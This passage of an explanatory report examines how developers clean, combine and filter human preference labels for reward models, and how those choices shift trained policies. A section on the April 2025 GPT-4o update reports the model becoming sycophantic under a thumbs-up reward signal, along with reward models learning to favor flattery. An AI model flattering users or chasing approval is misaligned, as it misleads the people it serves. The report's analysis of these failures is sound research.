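| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Keep complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Only removal by committee majority beat no cleaning on all four datasets. Across all 13 methods, cleaning raised the average reward in 22 of 52 cases. Five methods had one version that removed labels and another that flipped them. Removal helped in 13 of 20 cases, and flipping in 3. Yeh and Li examined 50 HelpSteer2 pairs flagged by the committee and found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings or requests to describe products without any product data. Flipping the label doesn't make such a pair useful, and some of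 the flagged labels were correct.

Removal by committee majority also worked well with other training algorithms. With seven alternatives to DPO, it raised the average reward in 26 of 28 cases. With four other base models, it did so in 11 of 16 cases. On HelpSteer2, which Nvidia had already filtered heavily, it helped only one of those four models, by 0.004 points. Keeping complex prompts helped in 7 of the 16 cases.

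In the table, removing the pairs that the whole committee rejects roughly halved the average reward on PKU-SafeRLHF, while removing all the pairs that a majority rejects raised it by a third. This is odd because the first set of pairs is a subset of the second. Training runs may therefore vary a lot by chance.

Yeh and Li judged success with GPT-4o, which was also one of the cleaners, and with a reward model that had not taken part in the cleaning. That reward model is probably not very independent of the committee, which came from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that 16 of the top 20 models on that leaderboard shared a base model or had very similar training data, and it includes the family of Yeh and Li's reward model in this group. Yeh and Li reported GPT-4o's judgments as win-or-tie rates, which exceed 0.5 for two equally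 good models whenever there are ties. If 30% of comparisons were ties, equal models would score 0.65.

Yeh and Li compared GPT-4o's judgments with human judgments on 50 prompts and report high agreement. This supports GPT-4o as a judge of ordinary quality on one dataset, but it doesn't show which of the removed labels were wrong. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without verified labels they can't measure how many errors a filter catches or how many correct labels it removes.

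### Curation with people in the loop

*Skywork-Reward-V2*, from July 2025, gave people a larger role. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. Human annotators first checked a small set with search engines and language models, running code where needed. Language models then labeled more pairs, with similar human-checked examples in the prompt. The team trained a reward model on those labels and looked for new pairs similar to the ones it got wrong. After eight rounds, with just under a million pairs, they automated the process. One filter kept a pair if the best reward model agreed with its label and otherwise sent it to language-model judges. A stricter filter required agreement from a second reward model trained only on human-checked data.

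The resulting 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding discarded pairs with their labels flipped raised the average to 88.6%, whereas flipping labels had usually hurt performance in PrefCleanBench. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues put all human-labeled pairs in the early, human-supervised stage. The labels flipped in the automatic stage came from other models, so flipping them did not override any human's judgment.

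In a controlled test of one round, filtering by language models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, while filtering by people improved it by 2.3. In another test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points, while those who also had guidelines for each pair and could use outside tools added 3.2.

Fewer than 20 annotators set the standard for all 26 million pairs. They prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide on, so the selection effect applies here too. Liu and colleagues say that their protocol may miss minority preferences and that some discarded pairs are neither wrong nor useless.

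### Keeping the judgments a model contradicts

Contradicted labels can also be the most informative. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for seven countries on the PRISM data, starting from a general reward model. They removed the pairs on which the general model already agreed with a country's raters, and gave each remaining pair less weight the more strongly the general model disagreed. A pair has a weight of 0.37 if the general model scores the response the raters rejected 1 point higher, and 0.05 if it scores it 3 points higher.

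Oh and colleagues don't assume that the general model is right. They reason that a small disagreement is probably a real cultural difference, while a large one is more likely to be an error or an extreme view. They tested each country's model on all of that country's held-out pairs, and separately on the pairs where the general model had contradicted the raters. These are the average accuracies with the smaller of two base models:

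| Training data | All held-out pairs | Pairs the general model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All the country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| All pairs, with down-weighting | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filtered pairs only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Filtered pairs, with down-weighting | 62.7% | 40.6% |

Down-weighting alone made the models worse at predicting what sets a country's raters apart, with the score falling from 27.4% to 18.2%. Oh and colleagues consider a low score partly desirable, since a high one may mean the model has become skewed toward extreme views. That is a value judgment about how far a country's model should be allowed to depart from the general one. Combining both steps improved both measures compared with using all the data, but the overall gain was only 0.6 points, and with the larger base model the combination did worse (61.4% against 62.9%).

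### When the majority's model decides what is an error

Suppose 60% of raters prefer blunt feedback on their writing and 40% prefer gentle feedback. A reward model trained on their pooled judgments scores the blunt response higher, which contradicts every label from the 40%. Dropping those labels raises the share favoring bluntness from 0.6 to 1. The reward gap that best fits the labels was 0.41, but now no finite gap fits best. Flipping the labels instead gives the same share and keeps more data. A new reward model fits the cleaned labels better, and a judge with the majority's taste prefers the resulting policy. These results would be the same if the 40% had been misclicks, so they can't show that the minority's labels were errors.

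Higher accuracy after cleaning is weak evidence that a filter removed errors. In the 2024 study, the validation labels came from the same pool of raters as the training labels, so a model that predicts the majority better will score higher whether or not the minority's labels were mistakes. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* had already warned in 2019 that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of workers who trained it, since this shows only that training fitted their judgments. It also noted that quality control is difficult when similar responses have no clear right answer.

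A larger committee doesn't solve this if its members were trained on similar data. A filter needs some evidence from outside the labels, such as a fact check, a program that fails when run, or the rater's own second look at the item.

### The case for filtering

Real errors are common enough to matter, as the reply "That's a tough one" illustrates. Training on them wastes data and can teach the model the wrong thing. For factual pairs, the unanimity filter above removes nearly all of these errors, with modest downsides.

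A small, carefully selected dataset can also work better than a much larger one. In an early version of the Skywork project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial dataset brought almost no improvement, while 290,000 curated pairs were enough to train a model that beat the best earlier open reward model. A reward model trained on about 10,000 HelpSteer2 pairs scored 88.8% on RewardBench, compared with 73.9% for the same base model trained on Anthropic's much larger dataset. The HelpSteer2 comparison is weaker evidence for filtering, because the two datasets also differ in prompts, responses and raters.

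Dropping uncertain labels doesn't always help. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than omitting them. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, so a developer can sometimes improve doubtful labels by collecting more labels for the same item.

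### Telling removed errors from removed opinions

The simplest check is to compare removal rates across topics. If three raters share a view and each makes a mistake 5% of the time, a unanimity filter removes 14% of pairs, whatever the topic. A removal rate of 72% on value-laden pairs is far too high to result from mistakes alone. Comparing removal rates across groups of raters shows whether the filter mostly removes the judgments of certain groups.

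Counting the dissenters also helps distinguish real disagreement from error. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) used only items with at least four raters, because one dissent among three may be a wrong click, while two random errors on an item might be 100 times less likely than one. With three raters, the ratio is about 100 if each makes errors 1% of the time, but only 9 if each makes errors 10% of the time. A second dissenter is therefore good evidence of real disagreement when errors are rare, and a rule that keeps only the three closest of five scores can discard that evidence.

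A more direct check is to show raters a mix of their removed and kept judgments without saying which are which. If they reverse most of the removed judgments but few of the kept ones, the filter is removing slips. If they reverse both at about the same rate, it is removing opinions. Raters can repeat a factual mistake on the second look, so factual claims also need to be checked against an outside source.

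Developers can test a filter before relying on it by flipping some verified labels. They should also include verified labels from people who consistently hold a minority view, and check whether the filter treats these differently from the flipped ones. Comparing the filter with random removal of the same number of pairs shows whether the selection matters. When Oh and colleagues ran this comparison, accuracy was 63.7% with their filter and 60.3% with random removal. The people who evaluate the trained model should include some whose views the filter tended to remove.

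A developer may still want a filter that turns out to remove raters' opinions, for instance to give a product a consistent tone. But using it means choosing whose preferences the model should follow, and calling it data cleaning hides that choice.

A developer who wants to remove errors but keep opinions can apply strict filters only to factual pairs and use vote shares for the rest. Language models can sort millions of pairs this way, though imperfectly. Liu and colleagues had language models tag each pair as objective or subjective, and human checkers agreed with 87.4% of the tags in a sample of 500.

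## How much the choices change the trained model

Whether a filter removes errors or opinions matters little unless the difference changes the trained model. In theory, the choices a developer makes before training can change a model a great deal. Experimental results are more mixed, partly because the experiments measure different things.

### From five scores to a policy

The table below collects results for the five-rater example and adds how often the ideal policy would write A rather than B. These frequencies are for a reference model that writes A and B equally often and a β of 0.5, where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from that model. Earlier examples used a β of 0.1, which gives far more extreme odds.

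| Treatment of +1, +1, +1, 0 and −3 | Best gap | Odds of A over B | B's share if A and B are the only options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight judgments by strength | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Soft label for each grade | 0.24 | 1.6 | 38% |
| Vote share, tie as half a win | 0.85 | 5.4 | 16% |
| Vote share, tie dropped | 1.10 | 9 | 10% |
| Margin, tie dropped | 1.71 | 30 | 3% |
| Majority vote, then smoothing with e at 0.1 | 2.20 | 81 | 1% |
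| Majority vote alone | No finite value | No upper limit | Falls toward 0% |
| Keep only strong preferences | No finite value, in B's favor | Falls toward 0 | Rises toward 100% |
| Keep only unanimous pairs | No data | Depends on other pairs | Depends on other pairs |

The raters' scores are the same in every row. If 100 users sent this prompt, about 38 would get B from a policy trained with a soft label for each grade, and about one would get it from a policy trained on a smoothed majority vote. Real training won't match these ideal figures exactly.

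### What rescaling can undo

Some of these differences disappear if the developer rescales the rewards, which has the same effect as changing β. A policy trained on smoothed majority labels with β at 1 would favor A by 9 to 1, and so would a policy trained on vote shares with β at 0.5. Developers often try several values of β and keep the one that performs best in tests, so they may cancel part of the difference without noticing.

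Rescaling multiplies every gap by the same factor, so it can't restore differences between pairs. Suppose nine of ten raters prefer C to D in a second pair. With vote shares, the gap for that pair is 2.20, twice the 1.10 for A and B. A majority vote smoothed with an e of 0.1 gives both pairs a gap of 2.20, and dividing both gaps by the same number leaves them equal. Rescaling also can't turn a gap of 0 into a preference or bring back a pair that a filter removed.

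The size of the gaps matters less for some uses of rewards. If a reward model is used only to pick the best of several finished responses, it would pick A in every row with a positive gap.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, is an intermediate case. It samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward and divides by their standard deviation. If it sampled only A and B, their adjusted rewards would be equally far apart whether the original gap was 0.24 or 2.20. In a larger group, the adjustment preserves the relative distances between responses but removes differences in overall spread between prompts. A prompt on which raters only slightly preferred some responses can therefore change the policy about as much as one on which they strongly agreed.

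### The order of the steps

The order of two steps can also change the result. Suppose a developer averages the five scores and also converts positive numbers to +1 and negative numbers to −1. Averaging first gives 0, a tie. Converting first turns the −3 into −1, so the average is +0.4 and A wins.

The order of smoothing and voting also changes the target. A majority vote followed by smoothing gives a target of 0.9. If the developer smooths each rater's label before taking the majority, A still has the most votes and the target is 1, so the smoothing has no effect.

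The order of the filtering steps can also affect how much data is left. Suppose three raters judge each pair, and each independently has a 60% chance of preferring A, a 30% chance of calling a tie and a 10% chance of preferring B. If the developer first requires all three to name the same winner, 22% of the pairs remain. If the developer drops the ties first and then requires the remaining raters to agree, 74% remain, but in about a quarter of those only one rater picked a winner.

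### Training the same models on differently processed ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct experiment on these choices. The team had 1,095 people in the US and Germany each rate five responses to prompts about gender. A model without safety filters had written the responses, some of them under instructions such as to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy. Participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that a response was toxic, and also rated it on four other qualities. This produced 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses, about three each. On average across the five qualities, raters gave different answers for 85% of the responses.

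The team processed the toxicity ratings in five ways and used DPO to train seven open models on each version. The models had 1 to 14 billion parameters, and all were "uncensored" versions with little or no tendency to refuse. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of their responses from 0 to 1. These are the changes from the original models, pooled across all seven:

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
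|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round to the nearest category | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's answer, chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only items with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters contains useful information, and that majority voting and consensus filters weaken training by suppressing minority views.

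Another experiment kept every rating but made the scale coarser. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five categories, 0.225 with three (disagree, neutral, agree) and 0.198 with two. The difference between five and two categories was statistically significant (p = 0.014). The paper gives almost the same p-value for the difference between five and three but calls that difference marginal. The second p-value is probably a misprint, since the difference between five and three is less than half as large.

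They also trained models on ratings from different groups of people, with equal numbers of ratings in each comparison. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. None of these choices significantly affected the quality that the ratings did not measure.

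By this measure, using averages instead of majority votes (a difference of 0.071) mattered about twice as much as replacing every male rater with a female one. But agreement on toxicity was low within each group, with Krippendorff's α (on the same scale as κ) between 0.33 and 0.44.

The results on emotional awareness are hard to interpret. Black and conservative participants rated the original responses higher for emotional awareness than White and liberal participants did, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. One possible reason is that GPT-4o-mini's scores match the standards of White and liberal raters more closely. If so, a lower score doesn't show that a model serves the people whose ratings it was trained on less well.

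The choice of treatment also affected unrelated abilities in one model. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 answered 59.4% of 1,000 general-knowledge questions correctly after training on every rating, 53.3% after majority voting and 51.4% after the full-agreement filter. The differences for the other six models were smaller and went in both directions.

### Better labels or more of them

The five versions of the toxicity data also differed in size. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 labels, while a majority vote gives one for each of the 1,761 items. If raters disagreed about toxicity as often as they did overall, only about 260 items had full agreement. Ali and colleagues don't report how many training examples each version produced, but the full-agreement models probably learned from far fewer. Their poor result may therefore be only weak evidence that unanimous labels are worse per example.

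The same problem affects the comparison of scales. The two-category version excluded neutral ratings, so it had less data as well as less detail. Each training pair also matched a higher-rated response with a lower-rated one, so responses rated "disagree" and "strongly disagree" could form a pair on the five-point scale but were tied on the coarser ones. No participant used the coarser scales, which the team made afterward by merging categories.

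Majority voting and random selection may have scored alike because they often produce labels in the same way. With three raters and five categories, all three can choose different answers, and a random tie-break then picks one of them. Suppose each rater chooses one category half the time, another 20% of the time, and each of the other three 10% of the time. All three then agree on 14% of items, close to the observed rate, and all three differ on 31%. On the remaining 55%, two agree, and random selection picks the third rater's answer a third of the time. The two methods would therefore differ on only about 18% of the labels.

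Comparing averages with majority votes is fairer, because both give one label per item. Averaging reduced toxicity by 45% more than majority voting, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating, despite using a third as many labels. The amount of data is therefore unlikely to explain all the differences between the methods, although Ali and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison.

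But the success of averaging doesn't show that preserving disagreement helps. An average hides disagreement, since ratings of 1, 3 and 5 produce the same label as three 3s. Averaging would also help if the disagreement were pure noise, because the mean of three noisy ratings is more reliable than one of them. A majority vote also loses information by ignoring the order of the categories. If the ratings are 1, 4 and 5, it picks one of the three at random, while the average is about 3. So the experiment gives a good reason to avoid majority votes on a five-point scale with three raters, but weaker evidence that minority views made the models safer.

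Another result suggests that much of the fall in toxicity didn't depend on the toxicity labels. The differences Ali and colleagues report imply that training only on ratings of emotional awareness cut toxicity by about 0.146, almost as much as training on majority votes about toxicity. Perhaps almost any training that steers an uncensored model away from responses people disliked makes it less toxic. The effects may be smaller for models that have already had safety training.

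The training algorithm mattered too. When the team trained on both qualities together, DPO cut toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020.

The study also treats lower toxicity as success, which is a reasonable choice of goal but differs from matching what raters think. If most raters consider a blunt answer acceptable, a model that never gives one will score well on toxicity but represent those raters badly. Two experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scores on 50 responses and agreed with them 85% of the time. This supports using GPT-4o-mini for obvious cases, but gives little evidence of how well it scores answers on which participants disagreed.

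### Why reward models tolerate noisy labels

Other studies suggest that the details of labels matter much less. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) flipped labels at random in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on them. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs.

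If 90% of the labels for some kind of pair favor A, flipping 30% of all labels lowers that share to 66%. The reward gap that best fits the labels falls from 2.20 to 0.66, but A still has the higher reward, so the model's accuracy can stay the same. The ideal policy's odds of A over B, however, fall from 81 to just under 4 with β at 0.5. Shen and colleagues saw this shrinkage in their models. As they flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities moved toward 50%. On UltraFeedback, the models' average calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from actual frequencies, fell from 0.183 to 0.086, probably because the original model had been too confident.

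Reporting accuracy as a share of the model's best accuracy makes the models look more robust than they are, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. A model whose best accuracy is 70% could learn nothing and still keep 71% of it. If it kept 79%, its accuracy would be about 55%. The test also covers only random flips, whereas most disagreement over values isn't random.

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) argues that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. If so, it doesn't need to predict how many raters prefer one response to another, and developers don't need the Bradley–Terry model. The paper compares Bradley–Terry with an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The tests covered more than 12,000 setups, with six language models, two datasets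 and label error rates from 5% to 38%. The classifier usually did better, but Bradley–Terry was ahead when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

These results are only partial evidence that labels don't matter, since both kinds of reward model got worse as errors increased. The tests were also fairly forgiving. Existing reward models were used in place of raters, and the simulated errors were most common when two responses were almost equally good, where a mistake does little harm. Sun and colleagues measured success by having each reward model pick the best of 500 responses, which depends only on how it ranks them. They chose this method partly because running reinforcement learning for every setup would have cost too much. Their argument is sound for picking the best response, but not for training a policy with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

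The closest counterpart from 2026 to the experiment by Ali and colleagues used human judgments. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes the development of a chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three raters compared each pair of responses for how engaging they were. The developers then trained reward models on unanimous pairs only, on all labels including conflicting ones, or on one random label per pair. The table shows accuracy for the models that score one response at a time:

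| Training labels | Accuracy on one random rater's labels | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No training on these labels | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All labels | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

All three treatments helped on unanimous pairs, and their results were within half a point of one another. A unanimity filter also discards less data here than in the toxicity study, because raters agree fully much more often when choosing between two options than when using a five-point scale. *CharacterFlywheel* cautions that factual tasks may need stricter agreement than judgments of engagement do. The experiment didn't include majority voting. The developers also didn't train a chatbot on each version, so we don't know whether the chatbot's behavior would have differed.

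Other work from 2026 also leaves that question open. Chua and colleagues cite the toxicity study but did not train a model themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test how removing inconsistent raters affects a reward model. Muhumuza and colleagues hypothesize that their findings about classifiers extend to reward models.

### How accuracy can hide a reversal

A model's average accuracy can stay almost the same while its answers to disputed questions change completely. Suppose a test has 900 pairs on which raters are unanimous and 100 on which they split 55 to 45. Two reward models each get 85% of the unanimous pairs right. On the disputed pairs, the first always chooses the response the majority preferred, and the second always chooses the other one. If each test label comes from one random rater, the first model scores 82% overall and the second 81%. With 1,000 pairs, a difference that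 small could easily be chance, yet the models give opposite answers on every disputed pair. If the test included only the unanimous pairs, both would score 85%.

Muhumuza and colleagues found that hate-speech classifiers trained with different methods could have nearly the same overall accuracy but differ widely on some disputed posts.

Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between two responses' reward scores, which affects reinforcement learning. This may explain why studies that examine trained policies tend to report larger effects than studies of reward-model accuracy. In PrefCleanBench, for example, the choice of filter could raise the average reward by a third or cut it in half. But Nvidia's three ways of handling preference strength produced policies that scored almost the same. Studies of policies also usually report one average over all prompts, which can hide the same kind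 of reversal.

Zhang and colleagues found with MultiPref that a reward model trained on pooled labels often can't distinguish disputed pairs from those raters agree on. To find out whether a choice matters for disputed pairs, a developer has to collect several judgments per test item and score the disputed items separately.

### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. A change in reward signals contributed to the problem. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout.

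OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. User feedback can favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes it probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

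A made-up example shows how changes that are harmless on their own can add up. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and two new signals each favor the flattering answer by 0.6. The frank answer still leads by 0.4 with either new signal alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 with both, so a developer who tested each signal separately would not see the reversal. With equal starting odds and β at 0.5, the odds in favor of the frank answer are about 7 to 1 with the main signal alone, 2 to 1 with one new signal added, and 0.7 to 1 with both.

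OpenAI tested the combined model, and its standard evaluations mostly looked good. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. The user trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback used in training. If people tend to approve of flattery, a more flattering model will do well in such a trial.

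OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has not published a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs data, so we can't tell how much of the change came from that data. The case is reasonable evidence that a new source of judgments can help change a model's character while the usual averages look fine, but not that thumbs-up data alone caused the problem.

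*CharacterFlywheel* reports similar biases in models trained to predict which responses users would give a thumbs-up. Users often skipped the button when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer, so the models favored long answers over questions. Users also tended to press it at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The share of positive ratings differed for some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, so a model could score well by recognizing the kind of conversation instead of judging the response.

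The training of an earlier version of that chatbot had relied too heavily on a reward model. On conversations from ordinary users, the reward model scored that version's responses higher 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. On conversations from internal testers, it scored them higher only 43.7% of the time, and use of the chatbot fell by 2.9%. The developers then capped such win rates at 65%. They kept the thumbs-up predictions as one of several scores for choosing among finished responses, but did not use them as a reward in reinforcement learning.

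## Recording the choices so that others can check them

To find out how much these choices mattered for a particular model, someone has to rebuild its training targets in several ways and compare the results. A list of chosen and rejected responses isn't enough for that, because a reader who sees that A won can't tell whether five raters agreed or gave +1, +1, +1, 0 and −3.

### What a reader needs to rebuild the targets

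The reader needs the raw judgments, with an arbitrary code for each rater that shows which ones came from the same person. The developer's record should also include:

- the exact instructions and answer options, including any option for ties
- the rule for combining raters, and what happens when it produces a draw
- the number attached to each grade of preference, and any assumed error rate
- every filter, with the number of pairs and judgments it removed in each topic and rater group
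- the order of the steps
- the reason for each choice

Seemingly trivial details, such as how a program rounds, can change a label. Scores of +1 and 0 average to 0.5, which Python's built-in function rounds to 0 and Excel rounds to 1, so the same pair is a tie in Python and a win for A in Excel. If a program breaks ties at random, the record should include the random seed. A colleague can test the record by trying to produce exactly the same targets from it and the raw judgments alone.

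Coyne found that technical reports often justify such choices only partly, or not at all. When a report states a reason, readers can check it. If a developer says it took majority votes because most dissent came from misclicks, a reader can calculate whether misclicks could plausibly produce that much dissent.

### What existing formats cover

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known format for documenting data. Dataset makers answer questions about the data's purpose, contents, collection and upkeep. Three questions concern processing: whether the makers cleaned or labeled the data, whether they saved the raw version, and whether the software they used is available.

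Answers to such broad questions vary a lot. The datasheet for *MultiBench* (2021), a collection of datasets that combine text, images and other media, describes the processing as having "followed the convention in prior research". That is too vague to reproduce the processing, though most of the raw data is available. *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* (2022), a video dataset, withheld most of its software, partly because some of it was one-off scripts thought too simple to interest anyone. With preference data, a script like that may convert ties into wins.

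*MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020), a version for machine translation, dropped the processing questions because outside experts who filled in the form would probably not know the answers. This is a good reason for dataset makers to record the answers while they still remember them. The original questions remain in use, for example in *RSVideo* (2026), a test of models on satellite and aerial video. Gebru and colleagues never intended datasheets to track the history of each data point.

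Data Statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018 for language datasets, cover annotators' backgrounds but not how their answers were combined. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to what preference data need. It includes questions about the exact instructions, patterns of disagreement, and how individual responses relate to the final labels. Dataset makers who use it also state which perspectives they favored or screened out, and how.

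Two newer formats apply to whole models. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models have to summarize their training content on a template that the European Commission published in July 2025. The template mainly covers where data came from, copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, a few of which concern human-made data and how companies process it.

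| Item | Datasheets | Data Statements | CrowdWorkSheets | EU template | Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judgments | Whether the makers saved them | No | How they relate to the labels | No | Only outside access to data in general |
| Exact instructions | No | No | Yes | No | For the five largest human sources |
| Who the raters were | In part | Yes | Yes | No | Location and pay |
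| Combining rule | Under a general question | No | Yes | No | Under a general question |
| Filters | Under a general question | No | Screening of raters | Copyright and illegal content | Under a general question |
| Reasons for processing | No | No | For some choices | No | The purpose of each method |

None of the five formats has a specific question about draws, strength values, assumed error rates, the order of steps, or how many judgments a filter removed in each topic and rater group. They also don't require the name of whoever approved the choices. A thorough developer could report all of this under a general heading, but a vague answer would also be enough to complete that section.

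Adding a few questions to CrowdWorkSheets would work here, without the need for a sixth format. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposed the same approach for datasheets, after finding that they already covered much of what security reviewers need.

### What developers disclose now

Wan and colleagues gave 13 companies an average transparency score of 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The fall overstates how much companies' behavior changed, because the team added 55 new indicators and made several others stricter. But companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% in 2024.

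Scores were lowest for the properties of training data, which include whether outsiders could replicate the data. The average was 15%, and eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored zero. Releasing a model's weights doesn't imply openness about its data, since DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release weights and each scored 20%. IBM scored 100%, but even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that a reader could rebuild preference labels, because no indicator specifically covers them.

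Individual documents vary in the same way. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 says that paid workers chose between responses, but not how many people judged each pair or how the company combined their choices. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model gives a usable description of the rule for its helpfulness reward model, although the rater was another DeepSeek model. That model judged each pair four times, and the team averaged the scores and kept the 66,000 pairs with a difference of more than one point. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* went further by comparing three treatments of human labels, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison without the judgments.

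Some open datasets include individual raters' judgments. HelpSteer3's public files contain individual scores and written reasons as well as the combined label, but only for pairs whose scores were not too widely spread. MultiPref has four raters' separate judgments of each pair. PRISM links each rating to an anonymous participant and that person's survey answers, which makes it useful for studying how people differ. It is much less useful for testing rules that combine several raters' judgments, because participants held their own conversations and two people rarely rated the same response.

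In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) point out that developers sometimes adjust for differences between individual raters without documenting how. Developers have also seldom made their reward models public. Outsiders can look for faults in a closed chatbot by talking to it, but they can't test a private reward model this way, and its owner may reuse it to train the next chatbot.

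### An error that came to light because the raw data were public

UltraFeedback, the preference dataset scored by GPT-4, shows why it helps to release detailed ratings and written critiques along with overall scores. In late 2023, the data company Argilla noticed while browsing examples that some responses with the top overall score of 10 had harsh critiques. Many of them should have scored 1. UltraFeedback's makers later reported that 2,628 responses had a score of 10, and they used the detailed ratings and critiques to correct the faulty ones.

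The 2,628 responses with a score of 10 are only about 1% of the dataset's roughly 256,000 responses. But each prompt had four responses, and developers usually made the highest-scoring one the "chosen" response, so a response with a false 10 was nearly always chosen. If each of the 2,628 belonged to a different prompt, they determined the chosen response for up to 4% of prompts, though some of those scores were correct.

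Hugging Face had already trained a popular model, Zephyr, on pairs made from these scores. Argilla rebuilt the pairs from the detailed ratings and trained its own version, which did about as well on standard tests, so benchmark results alone would probably not have revealed the error. Argilla found it because the critiques were published with the scores. An AI gave these scores, but a faulty script can misread a person's scores just as easily.

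### How to run a sensitivity check

Besides recording its choices, a developer can run a sensitivity check, which repeats the work with other reasonable choices to see how much the original ones mattered. The idea comes from psychology, where Sara Steegen, Francis Tuerlinckx, Andrew Gelman and Wolf Vanpaemel introduced it in 2016 as multiverse analysis. They reanalyzed a study that linked women's menstrual cycles to their religious and political views. The original researchers had made many small decisions, such as how to define a fertile day and whom to exclude. Steegen and her colleagues ran the analysis with every reasonable combination of those decisions and found that the results depended heavily on them.

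For preference data, the procedure could look like this:

1. List the defensible alternatives for each step before seeing any results.
2. Rebuild the targets under every combination of alternatives.
3. Compare each version with the original. Count the pairs whose target crosses one half (a flip), the pairs that vanish, and the pairs whose target moves by at least 0.1. Break the counts down by topic and rater group.
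4. Train small reward models on the original version and on the few versions that differ most from it. Use the same number of pairs and several random seeds for each.
5. Test the models on new pairs with several judgments each, and report disputed pairs separately. Decide which pairs are disputed from the raw judgments, since a filter may have hidden the dispute.

The scores +1, +1, +1, 0 and −3 show why counting flipped labels alone is too crude a measure. Suppose the developer can drop the tie or count it as half a win for each side, ignore strength or use it as a weight (with 0 for a tie), and record the share of votes or a majority verdict. These eight combinations produce only four different targets. Four combinations give 0.5, two give 1, and the other two give 0.70 and 0.75. None flips the label to B, yet the best reward gap ranges from zero to infinity.

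The example also shows that counting the combinations that support a result makes no sense. The target of 0.5 comes up most often only because weighting by strength gives the same answer whatever the developer does about ties and majorities. A developer could make any result look stable by adding near-duplicates of the choices that produce it. The psychologists Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad made a related criticism in 2021, arguing that a multiverse should not mix equivalent choices with choices that are merely possible.

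Rebuilding the targets takes much less compute than training models on them. Three treatments of ties, three combining rules, three treatments of strength, two error rates and three filters give 162 versions of the targets. Training on every version with five seeds each would take 810 runs, so step 4 uses only a few versions.

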